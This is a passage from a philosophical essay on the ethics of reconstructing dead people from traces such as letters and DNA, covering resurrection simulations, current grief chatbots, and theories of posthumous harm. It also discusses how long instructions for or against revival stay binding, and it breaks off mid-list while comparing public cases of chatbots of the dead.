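# The ethics of reviving the dead from traces: consent, welfare and duties to the past

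## What would it mean to bring back a dead person from traces?

Technological resurrection is the return of the dead to life by scientific means. Nobody can do it, but a few philosophers and futurists have proposed ways it might one day be done. Some of their proposals need no preserved body and rely instead on traces, the information people leave behind, such as letters, photographs, medical scans, DNA, parish records and the memories of those who knew them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best human minds at almost every task, might use these traces to infer what a dead person's mind was like and then build that mind again. The Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov was already urging the resurrection of all ancestors in the nineteenth century.

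A revival means using traces of a dead person to create a conscious being who is meant to be that person, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The original is the person who died, and the reconstructed person is the being created. The revivers are the people, institutions or AI systems that decide on the revival and carry it out.

Revival from traces differs from cryonics, which stores a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of later repair. A frozen brain may still hold the structure that made up the person's memories and character, but with traces the brain is gone, and revivers have to infer that structure from the effects it left. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov rank cryonics as the most likely route because it rests on the fewest assumptions, and put reconstruction from traces next. They say none of the methods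 they list is currently possible.

### The main proposals

The most direct proposal starts with a working model of the human mind in general, which an AI then adjusts to fit one person. The AI sets basic facts such as gender, implants memories, tests how the model behaves, and keeps adjusting it until its behaviour matches the record. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, calls this "model tweaking". He says it needs a lot of well-organised data and expects it to produce only a rough model, something like a very advanced chatbot. The essay *Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* describes a more ambitious variant. Once billions of people have had their brains copied into computers, an AI would be trained on those minds, with their owners' consent, and would then generate minds that fit a given historical setting.

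A crude method similar to model tweaking already exists for living people. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes giving a language model (a program trained to continue text) a book-length description of someone. That person then repeatedly reads the model's answers and corrects the description, which a dead person could not do.

Another proposal is to look for a mind that could have developed from a person's DNA and what is known of their childhood conditions, and could then have produced their letters, books and recorded deeds. *Resurrecting all humans ever lived* uses Archimedes as its example. Only some possible brains could have written his works, fewer of those could have belonged to a Greek of the third century BCE, and his DNA, if anyone found it, would narrow the set further. The essay suggests that a single mind might eventually remain. This last step is doubtful because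 identical twins share their DNA and still become two people, so most of the narrowing has to come from the records. Archimedes' surviving works contain very little about his personal memories, such as those of his mother, so a great many different minds could have written them.

The resurrection simulation is the largest of the schemes. A computer would run a stretch of the Earth's history forward and force it to agree with all the surviving evidence. Jacob Cannell outlined the idea in 2012 in *Resurrection through simulation*, on the forum LessWrong. Turchin sets out the procedure in six steps.

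1. The AI gathers every available piece of data about the past, from brain scans and videos to whatever a very fine-grained archaeology can recover.
2. It runs human history from known starting conditions and steers it towards known results. Homer has to compose the *Iliad*.
3. Whenever someone dies in the simulation, the AI records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and fills in only their after-effects.
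5. At the end it holds approximate models of most people who ever lived, each as they were at death.
6. It places these minds in a second simulation, an "afterlife" that may at first match their religious expectations, and gradually teaches them where they are.

Turchin argues that simulating everyone is efficient, even if the aim is to recover one person. The AI cannot simulate a grandmother's life without her neighbours, employer and children, so it has to simulate hundreds of other people anyway. Each piece of evidence also bears on many minds at once. For example, if a town had a tower, everybody in the town knew about it. Turchin thinks a civilisation with the energy of one star could run the whole simulation.

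One objection is that no one could recompute a century of human thought, since no one can forecast the weather more than a few weeks ahead. Cannell replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a forecaster has to predict one unknown future state, whereas a resurrection simulation fills in detail between points that the records already fix. The reply holds where those points are close together. Where they are far apart, many different histories fit the evidence equally well, and the simulation cannot determine which of them happened.

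Turchin calls this the lost information problem and illustrates it with a man named Bob, who wants back a friend named John whose surname he remembers only as Smith or Simpson. If the revivers toss a coin and build John Simpson, Bob may be content, since the result matches everything he knows. But John Smith, the man who died, has gained nothing. Turchin responds by supposing that other universes exist, that Simpson was the real friend in one of them, and that another Bob there is tossing the same coin, so that across all the universes each John comes back as often as he should. He concedes that without such a multiverse Bob gets only an imperfect copy. Even for readers who don't believe the remedy, the example shows that satisfying the people who miss someone is different from bringing that person back.

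### How many dead, and what they left

Some advocates want to revive everyone. The most commonly quoted estimate of how many people have ever lived comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 117 billion births up to 2022, with about 8 billion of those people then alive. PRB assumes population sizes and birth rates for successive periods, starting with two people in 190,000 BCE, and adds up the births. It calls the work part science and part art.

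Other calculations give quite different totals. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* uses older PRB data to get about 93 billion by one method and more than 140 billion by a simpler one. The blog post *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, with a range of roughly 54 to 83 billion. It differs from PRB mostly on life expectancy. PRB assumes that people lived about ten years on average for most of human history, which implies a very high birth rate. The blogger could find no documented population with a life expectancy that low over any sustained period, and uses 24 years for farming societies. That assumption seems better supported, though the blogger admits that the population figures for the deep past are guesses. Subtracting the roughly 8 billion people now alive leaves about 109 billion dead by PRB's estimate and 57 billion by the blogger's.

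On the lower count, more than four-fifths of the dead were born before 1800, when nobody could leave a photograph or a sound recording. Perhaps half of all children in earlier societies died before the age of five. Most of the dead have therefore left almost no traces beyond perhaps some DNA in the soil and what a historian could say about anybody in that place and century. Turchin accepts that his simulation would work tolerably for people who died recently but fail for those who died before some point in the past. He proposes to give people without traces random characters, or to replace them with background figures like those in a video game, but neither measure would bring those people back to life.

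### What exists in 2026

Companies already sell products that they sometimes market as reunion with the dead. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes chatbots, cloned voices and video avatars that draw on a dead person's messages, posts and recordings and answer in the first person. A text service may charge a few dollars a session, while a custom video avatar may cost thousands. In China, some firms have offered a moving, speaking portrait for 20 yuan, about three dollars. At a sentencing in Arizona in 2025, an avatar of the murdered man, Christopher Pelkey, addressed the court with a statement his family had arranged. The trade has kept growing, according to Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026). CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026) covers startups that use emails, photos and voice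 recordings.

All of these imitate how a dead person spoke, and there is no good reason to think that any of them is conscious. A mourner's sense of recognition is also weak evidence that the imitation is accurate. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than correct facts in making such a chatbot feel real.

Better tests come from "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular living person would. Researchers can check a twin's answers against that person's, which no one can do for the dead. People do not answer the same questionnaire identically twice, so researchers usually compare a twin's accuracy with how closely the person's own answers match on a second sitting. Twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys reached 86% of that level, according to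 *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Another set, given more than 500 answers from each person, reached about 88% but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

Few of the dead answered 500 questions while alive. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what people really leave behind. They gave four families of language model a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them. For people with unusually high or low scores, the models' answers often drifted towards the average, and more text did not reliably help. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by late 2026, so we can infer little from the result about what a superintelligence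 could do. It does show how easily a model's portrayal of a plausible average person can pass for a particular one. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation", since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

### Is anyone there, and is it the same person?

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) separates two questions about whether someone survives being copied into a computer: will the result be conscious, and will it be that person? If the technology to revive the dead existed, the ethics of using it would depend on the same two questions.

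Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever it is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, until no neurons remain. The person behaves as before throughout. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while the person noticed nothing and insisted that all was well. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the person would remain conscious.

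The argument applies to a system that duplicates the working parts of a brain, but not to a program that duplicates only what a person would have said, which is what all current imitations are meant to do. Chalmers thinks detailed video and brain images might in principle let a superintelligence build something close to a working duplicate. Reviving someone from a handful of letters would require inventing a great deal of detail, though the resulting being could still be conscious.

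Identity is harder, because a perfect likeness does not settle it. An exact twin of a living man has the same thoughts and feelings but is still someone else. The man may take comfort in knowing that the twin will outlive him, but he will still die. On what Chalmers calls the pessimistic view, rebuilding Einstein from records would at best produce a copy of him. On the optimistic view, it would be like Einstein waking from a long coma. People who think survival depends on continuity of memory and character tend towards optimism, while those who think it depends on a living brain or body tend towards pessimism. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he would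 hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain.

Revival from traces adds two difficulties. The first is that a reconstruction reaches a person's pattern by inference, whereas a brain scan copies it directly from the brain. In the discussion under Cannell's post, a commenter doubted that a matching pattern with a different causal history would be the same person. Cannell's side answered that the match would be no coincidence, since the revivers would have reproduced the history that made the person. The second difficulty is that the match would be inexact. *Resurrecting all humans ever lived* proposes the generous standard that a reconstruction is good enough if it differs from the original by less than people differ from their own younger selves. But people grow out of their younger selves, and a reconstruction does not grow out of the original in that way. Two teams could also make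 separate reconstructions from the same traces, and each reconstruction would sincerely claim to be the same person.

### Whose interests are at stake

The person who died had wishes, secrets and a reputation, and perhaps an interest in living again. The reconstructed person, if conscious, can suffer or flourish and will want some say in what happens next. Other people alive at the time also have interests, including mourners who want a particular person back and strangers who might have used the same resources. These interests can conflict. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a form of revival in which any mind that meets the relatives' expectations counts as a success. A mother could get back the affectionate son she remembers. But this would rewrite the character of the son who died, who had perhaps stopped speaking to her, and the new son would have to live as somebody built to please her.

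Which of these interests are in play depends on the answers about consciousness and identity.

| Case | Who has interests | Moral questions that arise |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious imitation | The original; other living people | Did the original agree? Does the imitation misrepresent them? Does it help or harm the bereaved? |
| Conscious new person who resembles the dead | The original; the reconstructed person; other living people | The questions above, and: was it fair to create someone with another person's memories? What care, freedom and legal standing do they need? |
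| The dead person returned | The original, who is now also the reconstructed person; other living people | Did they want to come back? Can their approval afterwards make up for not asking? Did anyone owe them a return? What may they reclaim of their old life? |

Revivers might not know whether they had brought back the same person, created a new person with her memories, or built an imitation that isn't conscious. Chalmers points out that no instrument detects consciousness, and a good enough imitation would claim to have it. Turchin and Chernyakov concede that, for now, no one can measure whether a copy is really the same person. Asking the revived person wouldn't settle it either, since a returned grandmother and a new woman with her memories would both recognise the kitchen and describe the same feelings about being home.

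## Can anything done after a death wrong the person who died?

If revivers produce only an unconscious imitation, or a new person with borrowed memories, the original person is still dead. They may still seem to have wronged her, for instance by publishing the private letters they worked from, but it is hard to explain how. Epicurus, writing in Greece around 300 BCE, argued that death is nothing to us, because while we are alive it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to anything that happens after we die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who believes in posthumous harm (harm to a person from something that happens after their death) has to name a victim, a harm, and a time at which the victim suffers it. While the person is alive, the event has not happened yet, and after her death there seems to be no victim.

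The challenge combines two claims, that the dead feel nothing and that the dead do not exist. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) turns each into a principle. Under the Experience Requirement, an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. Under the Existence Requirement, an event can be bad in itself for someone at a given time only if they exist at that time. The words "in itself" leave room for events that harm someone through their later effects. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house can harm a child born there two years later, because the child exists by the time the illness comes.

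### The victim is the person who was alive

Most defenders of posthumous harm still rely on George Pitcher's answer in his 1984 article "The Misfortunes of the Dead". Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher distinguishes the dead "post-mortem person" from the once-living "ante-mortem person" and holds that the ante-mortem person is the victim. Joel Feinberg defended the same view that year in *Harm to Others*. He had earlier suggested that a person's interests outlive them and are harmed in their place, but he gave up this idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

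On Pitcher's account, a man who wanted a cremation but is buried by his relatives was harmed while he was alive. The harm was having a desire that was going to fail. Critics object that the burial would then have to change the past. Defenders answer with cases in which a later event settles whether an earlier description is true. In Heathwood's version, Mia finishes a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but five years later she smokes another. This makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, without changing that cigarette. Pitcher, as quoted in Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her*, thought his critics wrongly pictured harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state". Feinberg dated the harm from the moment the person acquires the interest that will later fail, even if nobody can know about the harm until after the funeral.

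People's reactions to particular cases conflict. In *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, Scarre (2013) imagines King Priam dying content while the Greek fleet is still at sea. His children and his city are about to perish, and it seems wrong to say that everything went well for him just because he died first. Scarre also imagines a painter, "Vin Gough", who craves critical approval, dies miserable in a garret, and becomes famous only afterwards. By the same reasoning, his fame should have made his life better, which is hard to believe. Scarre's explanation is that we judge Priam by what became of his projects and the painter by what his days were like. That seems right, and it limits what the living can do for the dead. They can vindicate the painter's work, but they can't make his years in the garret any less wretched.

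### Boonin's argument, step by step

David Boonin argues in *Dead Wrong* (2019) that events after a person's death can harm that person. He begins with the painter Clyfford Still, who spent his career trying to keep his work either together in one museum or permanently out of public sight. Still got his museum about thirty years after his death. Boonin thinks this was good for him, and that splitting up and selling his roughly 2,400 works would have harmed him. Timmerman (2022), in the review *David Boonin*, sets out the argument's three premises.

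1. An act can harm a person who never feels any effect of it.
2. If so, then frustrating a person's desire harms them.
3. If frustrating a person's desire harms them, an act can harm them even when they are already dead.

Boonin supports the idea of unfelt harm with the example of Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be monogamous. Carol cheats on Bob, but he never finds out, and his experience is exactly what it would have been anyway. Boonin expects most readers to agree that she has harmed him. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that a victim can be unaware of an act and still feel its effects, as when a man loses his friends because of a slander he never hears. The dead feel no effects, so only a case like Bob's, with no felt effects, is a fair comparison. Readers who think Carol does Bob no harm can reject the argument at this step, and nothing later in it gives them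 a reason to reconsider.

Readers who agree about Bob may still doubt that his frustrated desire is the reason. Perhaps an honest relationship is part of a good life whether or not anyone wants one. Chan (2023), in the review *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, observes that Boonin's conclusion would still hold on this view, because goods of that kind can also fail after a death. A more awkward problem is that people frustrate one another's desires all the time. Walter Ott objects in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* that on Pitcher's similar definition of harm, nobody could grade students fairly or break up with a partner without harming someone. A defender can reply that a fair but low mark harms a student without wronging him. Derek Parfit's example is harder to answer. He meets a sick stranger, strongly hopes for a cure, and never hears of the stranger again. If the stranger is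 cured, that does not seem to make Parfit's own life go better.

Boonin therefore counts only desires that are relevant to the person's own life. Philosophers disagree about which desires those are. Scarre argues that the survival of Venice could count for a woman who devoted her life to saving the city. A person's own letters, voice and memories are much more obviously relevant to their life, so a refusal of revival or a wish not to be misrepresented would clearly count.

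The argument that frustrated desires can harm people after death faces the two objections already raised against Pitcher, that there is no victim and that causes cannot work backwards. Boonin replies that the victim suffers the harm while alive and holding the desire. He adds that Carol harms Bob the instant she cheats, however far away he is, although no physical influence can cross a large distance instantly. If that doesn't rule out harm in Bob's case, the impossibility of backward causation shouldn't rule it out in Still's. Timmerman calls the comparison impeccable but suspects that it is a reason to doubt that frustrated desires harm people at all. He also expects the book to persuade mainly readers who already share its starting judgments. This is fair, because Boonin shows that people who believe in unfelt harm have little reason to deny that events after death can harm someone, but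 he gives other people less reason to believe in unfelt harm in the first place.

### The case against

Christopher Belshaw, whom Scarre quotes, thinks that harm concerns a person's "internal condition", and that the dead have none. Belshaw imagines an author who spends years on a book that flops after their death. If the book had sold very well instead, the author's experience would have been the same. Scarre replies that this argument assumes only experience counts, which is the point in dispute.

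James Stacey Taylor argues for that point openly. According to Olick's (2013) review of his book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Taylor holds that a person's well-being depends only on the pleasures and pains they experience. He allows that a discovery made after a man's death can show him to have been a murderer all along. But harming someone means making them worse off, which Taylor treats as causal, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Heathwood thinks this objection is easy to answer. If having a doomed desire is itself bad for a person, then whatever makes it true that the desire was doomed also makes it true that they were worse off.

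Taylor also tries to explain why so many people believe in posthumous harm. He distinguishes harm *to* a person, which lowers her well-being, from harm *for* a person, which thwarts something she cared about. If a charity collapses after its founder's death, that is a harm for her but not to her. Olick wonders whether the two really differ. Taylor's position is at least consistent, but it implies that Carol left Bob no worse off.

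Kultgen offers a different argument against posthumous harm. In his example, Rosa dies at a hundred after a wonderful life, with one mild wish outstanding, that people will say only good things about her. Her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that insults her daily for thousands of years. If each insult harms Rosa a little, the total must eventually outweigh everything good in her life, so that her life was not worth living. Kultgen finds this incredible and concludes that posthumous harm is impossible. A less drastic response is that flouting one mild wish, however often, can do only limited harm to a life. Kultgen rejects that reply, but it seems easier to accept than his conclusion. The same question arises for a chatbot that holds thousands of conversations a day in a dead woman's voice, since it is hard to believe that each one harms her further.

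### Desires that changed

Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son deciding to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, skipping it does him no harm. The dead no longer have their wishes either, so it is unclear why the living should attend to them.

One answer is that some desires are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening wants to go only if they still feel like it then, whereas a desire to be cremated isn't conditional in this way. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, accepts the distinction but thinks it leaves a problem, because people also abandon unconditional desires. In Asker's example, Alex unconditionally wants Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" read at his funeral, but later decides that he wants "On Aging" instead. On Boonin's principle, a family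 that reads "On Aging" still does Alex some harm by frustrating the wish he gave up.

Boonin distinguishes harm to a life as a whole from harm to the part of it that remains. This distinction helps with the birthday case, because skipping the roller coaster can make the rest of the son's life go better. It doesn't help with Alex, who has no life remaining. Asker therefore adds a condition that frustrating a desire harms a person only if they do not abandon it before the time comes to fulfil it. Death ends a desire without the person changing their mind, so Alex's last choice of poem still counts, but the earlier choice he gave up does not.

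People also change their minds. Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, describes someone who wants cremation all their life but switches to burial in their last five minutes, and another who switches every day. Asker suggests counting only stable, long-held desires. This is enough to show that some posthumous harm exists, which is all Asker needs, but it gives no guidance to the family of the person who switched daily. Burkett mentions a more radical solution of counting only desires that a person still has when the event occurs, which rules out posthumous harm if the dead no longer exist.

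Burkett's main example is the film *As Deep as the Grave*, which uses generative AI to show the actor Val Kilmer. Kilmer took the role five years before his death in 2025 but was too ill to film any scenes. According to the director, Kilmer's family said he "really wanted to be a part of this". Kilmer had also helped to create an AI-powered voice for his part in *Top Gun: Maverick*. Burkett reasons that if frustrated desires are what harm the dead, this film does not harm Kilmer, though it might harm an actor who had objected. The evidence of Kilmer's wishes is second-hand, from relatives and a director who had an interest in finishing the film, and wanting to act in a film is different from wanting software to do it. Because of his voice work, the inference that he would have accepted the AI performance is still stronger than it would be for most dead actors. The case gives no evidence about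 whether Kilmer would have wanted to be revived, because the film only imitates him.

### Wronging without harming

Harming someone means making their life go worse, while wronging them means failing to give them what they are owed. A careful driver may harm a pedestrian in an accident without wronging him. If it is also possible to wrong a person without harming them, we might be able to decide whether the dead can be wronged without settling the dispute about well-being.

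Theories based on rights or promises allow that an act can wrong someone who has already died. Chan notes that breaking a deathbed promise may be wrong simply because it breaks a promise, whether or not the dead person's life goes worse as a result. Ernest Partridge holds that people can wrong the dead but cannot harm them. Boonin argues that people can wrong the dead because they can harm them. Some moral theories hold that every wrong to a person involves harming them. Anyone who combines such a theory with Taylor's account of well-being, which rules out harming the dead, has to say that nobody can wrong the dead.

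Taylor himself reaches that conclusion, arguing that the dead "have no rights to be violated". On his view, a man who breaks his promise to a dying friend does something wrong that concerns the friend but does not wrong the friend. Scarre finds this hard to accept and points out that a wrong needs a victim just as a harm does. He again gives Pitcher's answer that the victim is the friend as he was in life. Scarre adds that archaeologists may be right that opening a grave disturbs no spirits, but they may still wrong the people who took great care to lie undisturbed.

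We can explain why breaking the promise wrongs the friend without having to find a moment at which his well-being fell, because he was alive when he received the promise and it was about what would happen after his death. Sceptics can still insist, as Heathwood acknowledges, that people have to exist when someone violates their rights.

The law has generally accepted the sceptics' view of feelings. Bartholomew explains in University at Buffalo's *As generative AI brings dead celebrities back to life* that it regards the dead as incapable of embarrassment or other emotional harm. Writers on chatbots of the dead have begun to use Pitcher's vocabulary instead. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) quotes Harbinja, Edwards and McVey asking about "potential harm to the deceased's antemortem persona".

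### What revival would change

Almost all of this literature assumes that death is permanent. Heathwood says that if people went on having experiences in an afterlife, later events would benefit or harm them in the normal way and the puzzle would disappear. A successful revival would have the same effect, but after a gap in the person's experiences. Luper (2007), in *Mortal Harm*, calls a creature "responsive" at a time if its well-being can rise or fall at that time. A shoe is never responsive, while Socrates once was but no longer is, which is why Luper holds that nobody incurs harm while dead. If a reconstructed person really were the original, that person would be responsive again.

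Suppose Anna keeps a diary about a love affair. On her deathbed she asks her brother to burn it. He promises to, but leaves it in an attic. Two hundred years later, revivers find the diary, use it to rebuild her mind, and put the text in a public archive. Anna never said anything about revival.

Suppose first that the woman who wakes up is Anna. She discovers that the strangers looking after her have all read about the affair, and she is mortified. Even Taylor would have to call this a harm, since she feels the pain. The revivers could harm her by publishing the diary while she did not exist, just as the company with the toxic waste could harm someone who was not yet born. Anna can also complain that her brother, now long dead, broke his promise to her, or she can forgive him. If she never learns about the archive and it never affects her experience, she is in Bob's position, and philosophers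 will disagree about her as they do about him, but they can no longer object that there is nobody to harm.

Anna might also stop minding that the diary was published, since she wanted to hide the affair from her family and they have been dead for two centuries. Boonin's distinction between a whole life and the part that remains, which didn't help with Alex, is useful again here because Anna has a life ahead of her. Publishing the diary may have frustrated what she wanted in her first life without making her second any worse.

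If the woman who wakes up is somebody new, she still remembers asking a brother to burn a diary, and she is just as mortified. She can complain on her own behalf that the revivers exposed memories she experiences as her own. But the brother never promised her anything, and she cannot forgive him for what he did to Anna. Anna's complaint still belongs to the woman who died two hundred years ago. It holds only if Pitcher or Boonin is right about harm, or if a promise can bind the living after the person who received it has died. If Taylor is right, Anna has no complaint.

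Her complaint might be weak in any case. Scarre suggests that Priam would have cared less about the fall of Troy if it had come a century later, though a poet may care more about being read in two thousand years than in two hundred. Anna probably cared most about keeping her diary from people who knew her. Boonin suggests weighing such claims by the strength of the desires behind them, but Chan thinks this gives too little guidance. In the late 1700s, workers moved bones from the overflowing cemeteries of Paris to the Catacombs because the living needed the land. The dead would presumably have objected, but the living clearly benefited. The revivers' public archive is harder to excuse, because they could have used the diary to rebuild Anna without letting anyone else read it.

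The revivers also have to decide what to do with the archive before they know who will wake up. If it is Anna, her learning of the exposure can count as a harm under every theory discussed here. If it is someone new, the exposure can still hurt her, and it may wrong Anna as well. The revivers may also read the papers of Anna's neighbours to fill in details of her street, without ever rebuilding the neighbours. For those people death remains as final as Epicurus supposed, and any complaint they have must rest on what they wanted, or what others owed them, while they were alive.

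## Does an instruction left in life for or against revival bind later generations?

Some people will record explicit consent to revival, or an explicit refusal, while they are alive, and revivers may not read these instructions for centuries. Legal scholars have already proposed a way to refuse imitation by today's chatbots. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a suggestion by Harbinja and colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause. A woman who signs one may hate the thought of software using her voice and still be glad to be revived, so revivers could not simply read the clause as a refusal of revival. If she had instead permitted a chatbot, that permission would not allow them to revive her.

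### How long a refusal lasts

A "do not revive me" clause is more like a burial instruction than part of a will, because burial instructions concern the person's own body. A will disposes only of property, "everything you own, nothing you are", as an estates lawyer writes in National Magazine's *The right to stay dead*. Under German law, a person's stated burial wishes prevail, and close relatives decide only if the person left none, according to Conti's *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age*.

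Medical refusals are an even closer parallel to an instruction against revival, since they can determine whether someone goes on living. An advance refusal of treatment rules out particular treatments in case the patient later becomes unable to decide. Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not try to restart the patient's heart or breathing. Doctors generally have to follow a valid advance refusal even when treatment would probably save the patient. If a patient may refuse treatment that would give her another ten years of life, it is hard to see why she may not refuse a revival that would give her another thousand.

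Revivers have even more reason than doctors to obey a refusal. Staff who find a patient in cardiac arrest have minutes to act, and following a do-not-resuscitate order is usually final. Revivers who obey a refusal and later learn that it was a mistake can still revive the person, as long as the traces survive. But if they revive someone who meant her refusal, she wakes into a life she had ruled out and can leave it only by dying again.

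Laws often stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely, because living people need it. A refusal of revival deprives the living of very little. It may disappoint mourners, but after a few centuries they will have died too. On Asker's account, frustrating a desire harms someone only if they did not abandon it first, and the dead do not change their minds. The age of a refusal is therefore no reason in itself to ignore it.

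A better reason for setting aside an instruction is that the person was wrong about the future. Similarly, under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of medical treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the patient did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. Suppose Ruth writes in 2026 that nobody should revive her, because she would only be a chatbot owned by a company. By 2400, revivers can create conscious people and set them free. Her stated reason no longer applies, and she arguably never considered what they are offering. Martin, by contrast, writes that a life ought to end and that he has had his, and nothing the revivers have discovered since affects that reason.

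Everyone in 2026 has some false beliefs about 2400, so if one mistake were enough to cancel a refusal, revivers could cancel any refusal. The English test is stricter because it requires new facts that would have affected the decision. Ruth may have had other reasons that she never wrote down. Even if her refusal fails the test, the revivers still don't have her consent, and she is in the same position as people who left no instruction.

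If the revivers expect to produce only a new person with Ruth's memories, they are not forcing life on Ruth, but they are still using her letters for a purpose she ruled out.

### Suicide and weariness of life

Turchin considers people who died by suicide or "just became bored with life". He thinks revivers could solve most of their problems, such as unrequited love, humiliation and intense pain. This is plausible for many suicides. People often attempt suicide in a crisis, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Such a death is evidence that the person wanted to escape their situation, but they might still have accepted life in a better one. A terminally ill man who chose an assisted death, for example, may have badly wanted a healthy life.

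Neither death counts as an explicit refusal of revival or as consent to it. People who survive suicide attempts may differ from those who die, so revivers can't assume that the dead would have recovered in the same way. Anyone who also left a written refusal deserves the same hearing as Ruth or Martin. Evidence that they wrote it during a crisis may weaken the refusal, but much less if they had held the view for years.

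Turchin's remedy also doesn't address the state of mind in which people would wake. His resurrection simulation records each mind as it was at death, so a woman who died in despair would still feel it when she woke. Revivers could remove the despair beforehand, but they would then be altering her mind without asking her. If they left it, they would have to care for someone who might immediately want to die again.

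Someone can be weary of life without having any humiliation or pain to cure, like a woman of ninety who says after a good life that she has had enough. Her tiredness may come from an ageing body and lift in a healthy one. But she may also mean what Martin means, and if she put that in writing, revivers who treat it as a symptom are overruling her.

### Turchin's proposals for refusers

Turchin's most respectful suggestion is that an AI generating minds partly at random would not run any mind whose settings include a wish not to be revived. For people who refuse to be simulated, he proposes unconscious stand-ins. These would replace the refusers whenever they appeared in other people's lives, because their families and neighbours in the simulation need somebody to interact with.

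Using an AI stand-in without consciousness respects the wishes of a person who objected only to being conscious again. It overrides the wishes of someone who also objected to imitations, since the AI has to use her traces to make the stand-in behave as she did. It also works much better for a shopkeeper, whose stand-in needs a few phrases, than for a mother, whose stand-in would have to raise a child convincingly for twenty years. If functionalists such as Chalmers are right, a stand-in detailed enough to do that might be conscious.

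Turchin suggests dividing the minds of people who do not want to be alive. He describes a person as made up of many parts with different goals, and not all of these parts want to die. In extreme cases, revivers could split someone into two personalities, keep the one that wants to live and switch off the other.

Most people who make a hard choice have some inclination the other way. A patient who refuses more chemotherapy may badly want to live, but she took that into account when she decided. Doctors who treated her on behalf of the part that wanted to live would be ignoring her decision. Turchin's proposal likewise overrides the refusal, though it appears to give each side what it wants. Turchin also gives no reason why the part that wants life should prevail, when the same procedure could justify killing an ambivalent person for the sake of the part that wants death. The survivor would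 lack whatever made the original refuse, so it is doubtful that the original has come back. If the part that refused is conscious, the revivers have woken someone who did not want to exist and then ended her life.

Turchin's last argument is for giving less weight to refusals by people who fear a hostile AI. He assumes a multiverse in which different civilisations have different ethics. Benevolent revivers would obey a refusal and hostile ones would ignore it, so a woman who refuses prevents only her benevolent revivals. If she is revived at all, it is then more likely to be by a hostile reviver. Turchin concludes that revivers should probably not take her refusal literally, but should work out what she would want if she knew this.

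Suppose benevolent revivers would bring her back in ninety places and hostile ones in ten. If she refuses and only the benevolent revivers comply, all of her revivals are hostile instead of a tenth, but there are still only ten of them, so her refusal causes no extra torment. The argument has force only for someone who cares about the proportion. Turchin does, because he treats it as her chance of finding herself in one place or another. The argument has no force for Martin, who wasn't afraid of anything. It also works better as advice to the living than as a justification for reviving people who refused. If someone reads it today and still refuses, revivers can't claim that she overlooked it.

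### What a yes can cover

A competent patient may refuse surgery for a foolish reason, but a surgeon can't operate without consent based on an adequate explanation. False beliefs therefore undermine consent more than refusal. Anyone who agrees in 2026 to be revived later is also agreeing to something nobody can yet explain.

The American cryonics organisation Alcor lets its members state how they would prefer to be revived. Biostasis' *Cryonics Revival Scenarios* discusses whether members can yet give informed consent to anything except biological repair of the preserved brain. It reports an argument by Alexandre Erler that repair is the prudent choice, because the person survives whichever theory of identity is correct. Running a scan of the brain on a computer might produce a different person, or no person at all. People who leave only traces have no brain to repair, so any permission they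 give for revival includes accepting that risk.

Consent can be valid even when the outcome is uncertain. The first volunteers for a new drug do not know what it will do to them, but they know who is running the trial and that they can leave. A person who writes "yes, revive me" does not know who the revivers will be or whether they would let her leave. Her instruction seems enough to authorise an attempt, but not everything the revivers might do afterwards. She could make her permission more informative by adding conditions, for example that she be reconstructed only once or that she be free to end her new life.

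Imitations of the dead already show how much a yes can leave open. Shi and DiFranzo compare four public cases.

- John Vlahos, who was dying, gave his son James about twelve hours of interviews for a program called Dadbot. It mostly drew on his recorded words. The public record contains no formal rule about who could later change the program, inherit it or delete it.
- Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build a voice that would answer new questions. His wife was to control it, but she was unsure whether she would use it.
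- Joshua Barbeau used old messages to make a chatbot of his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, through a service called Project December. The public record shows no permission from her.
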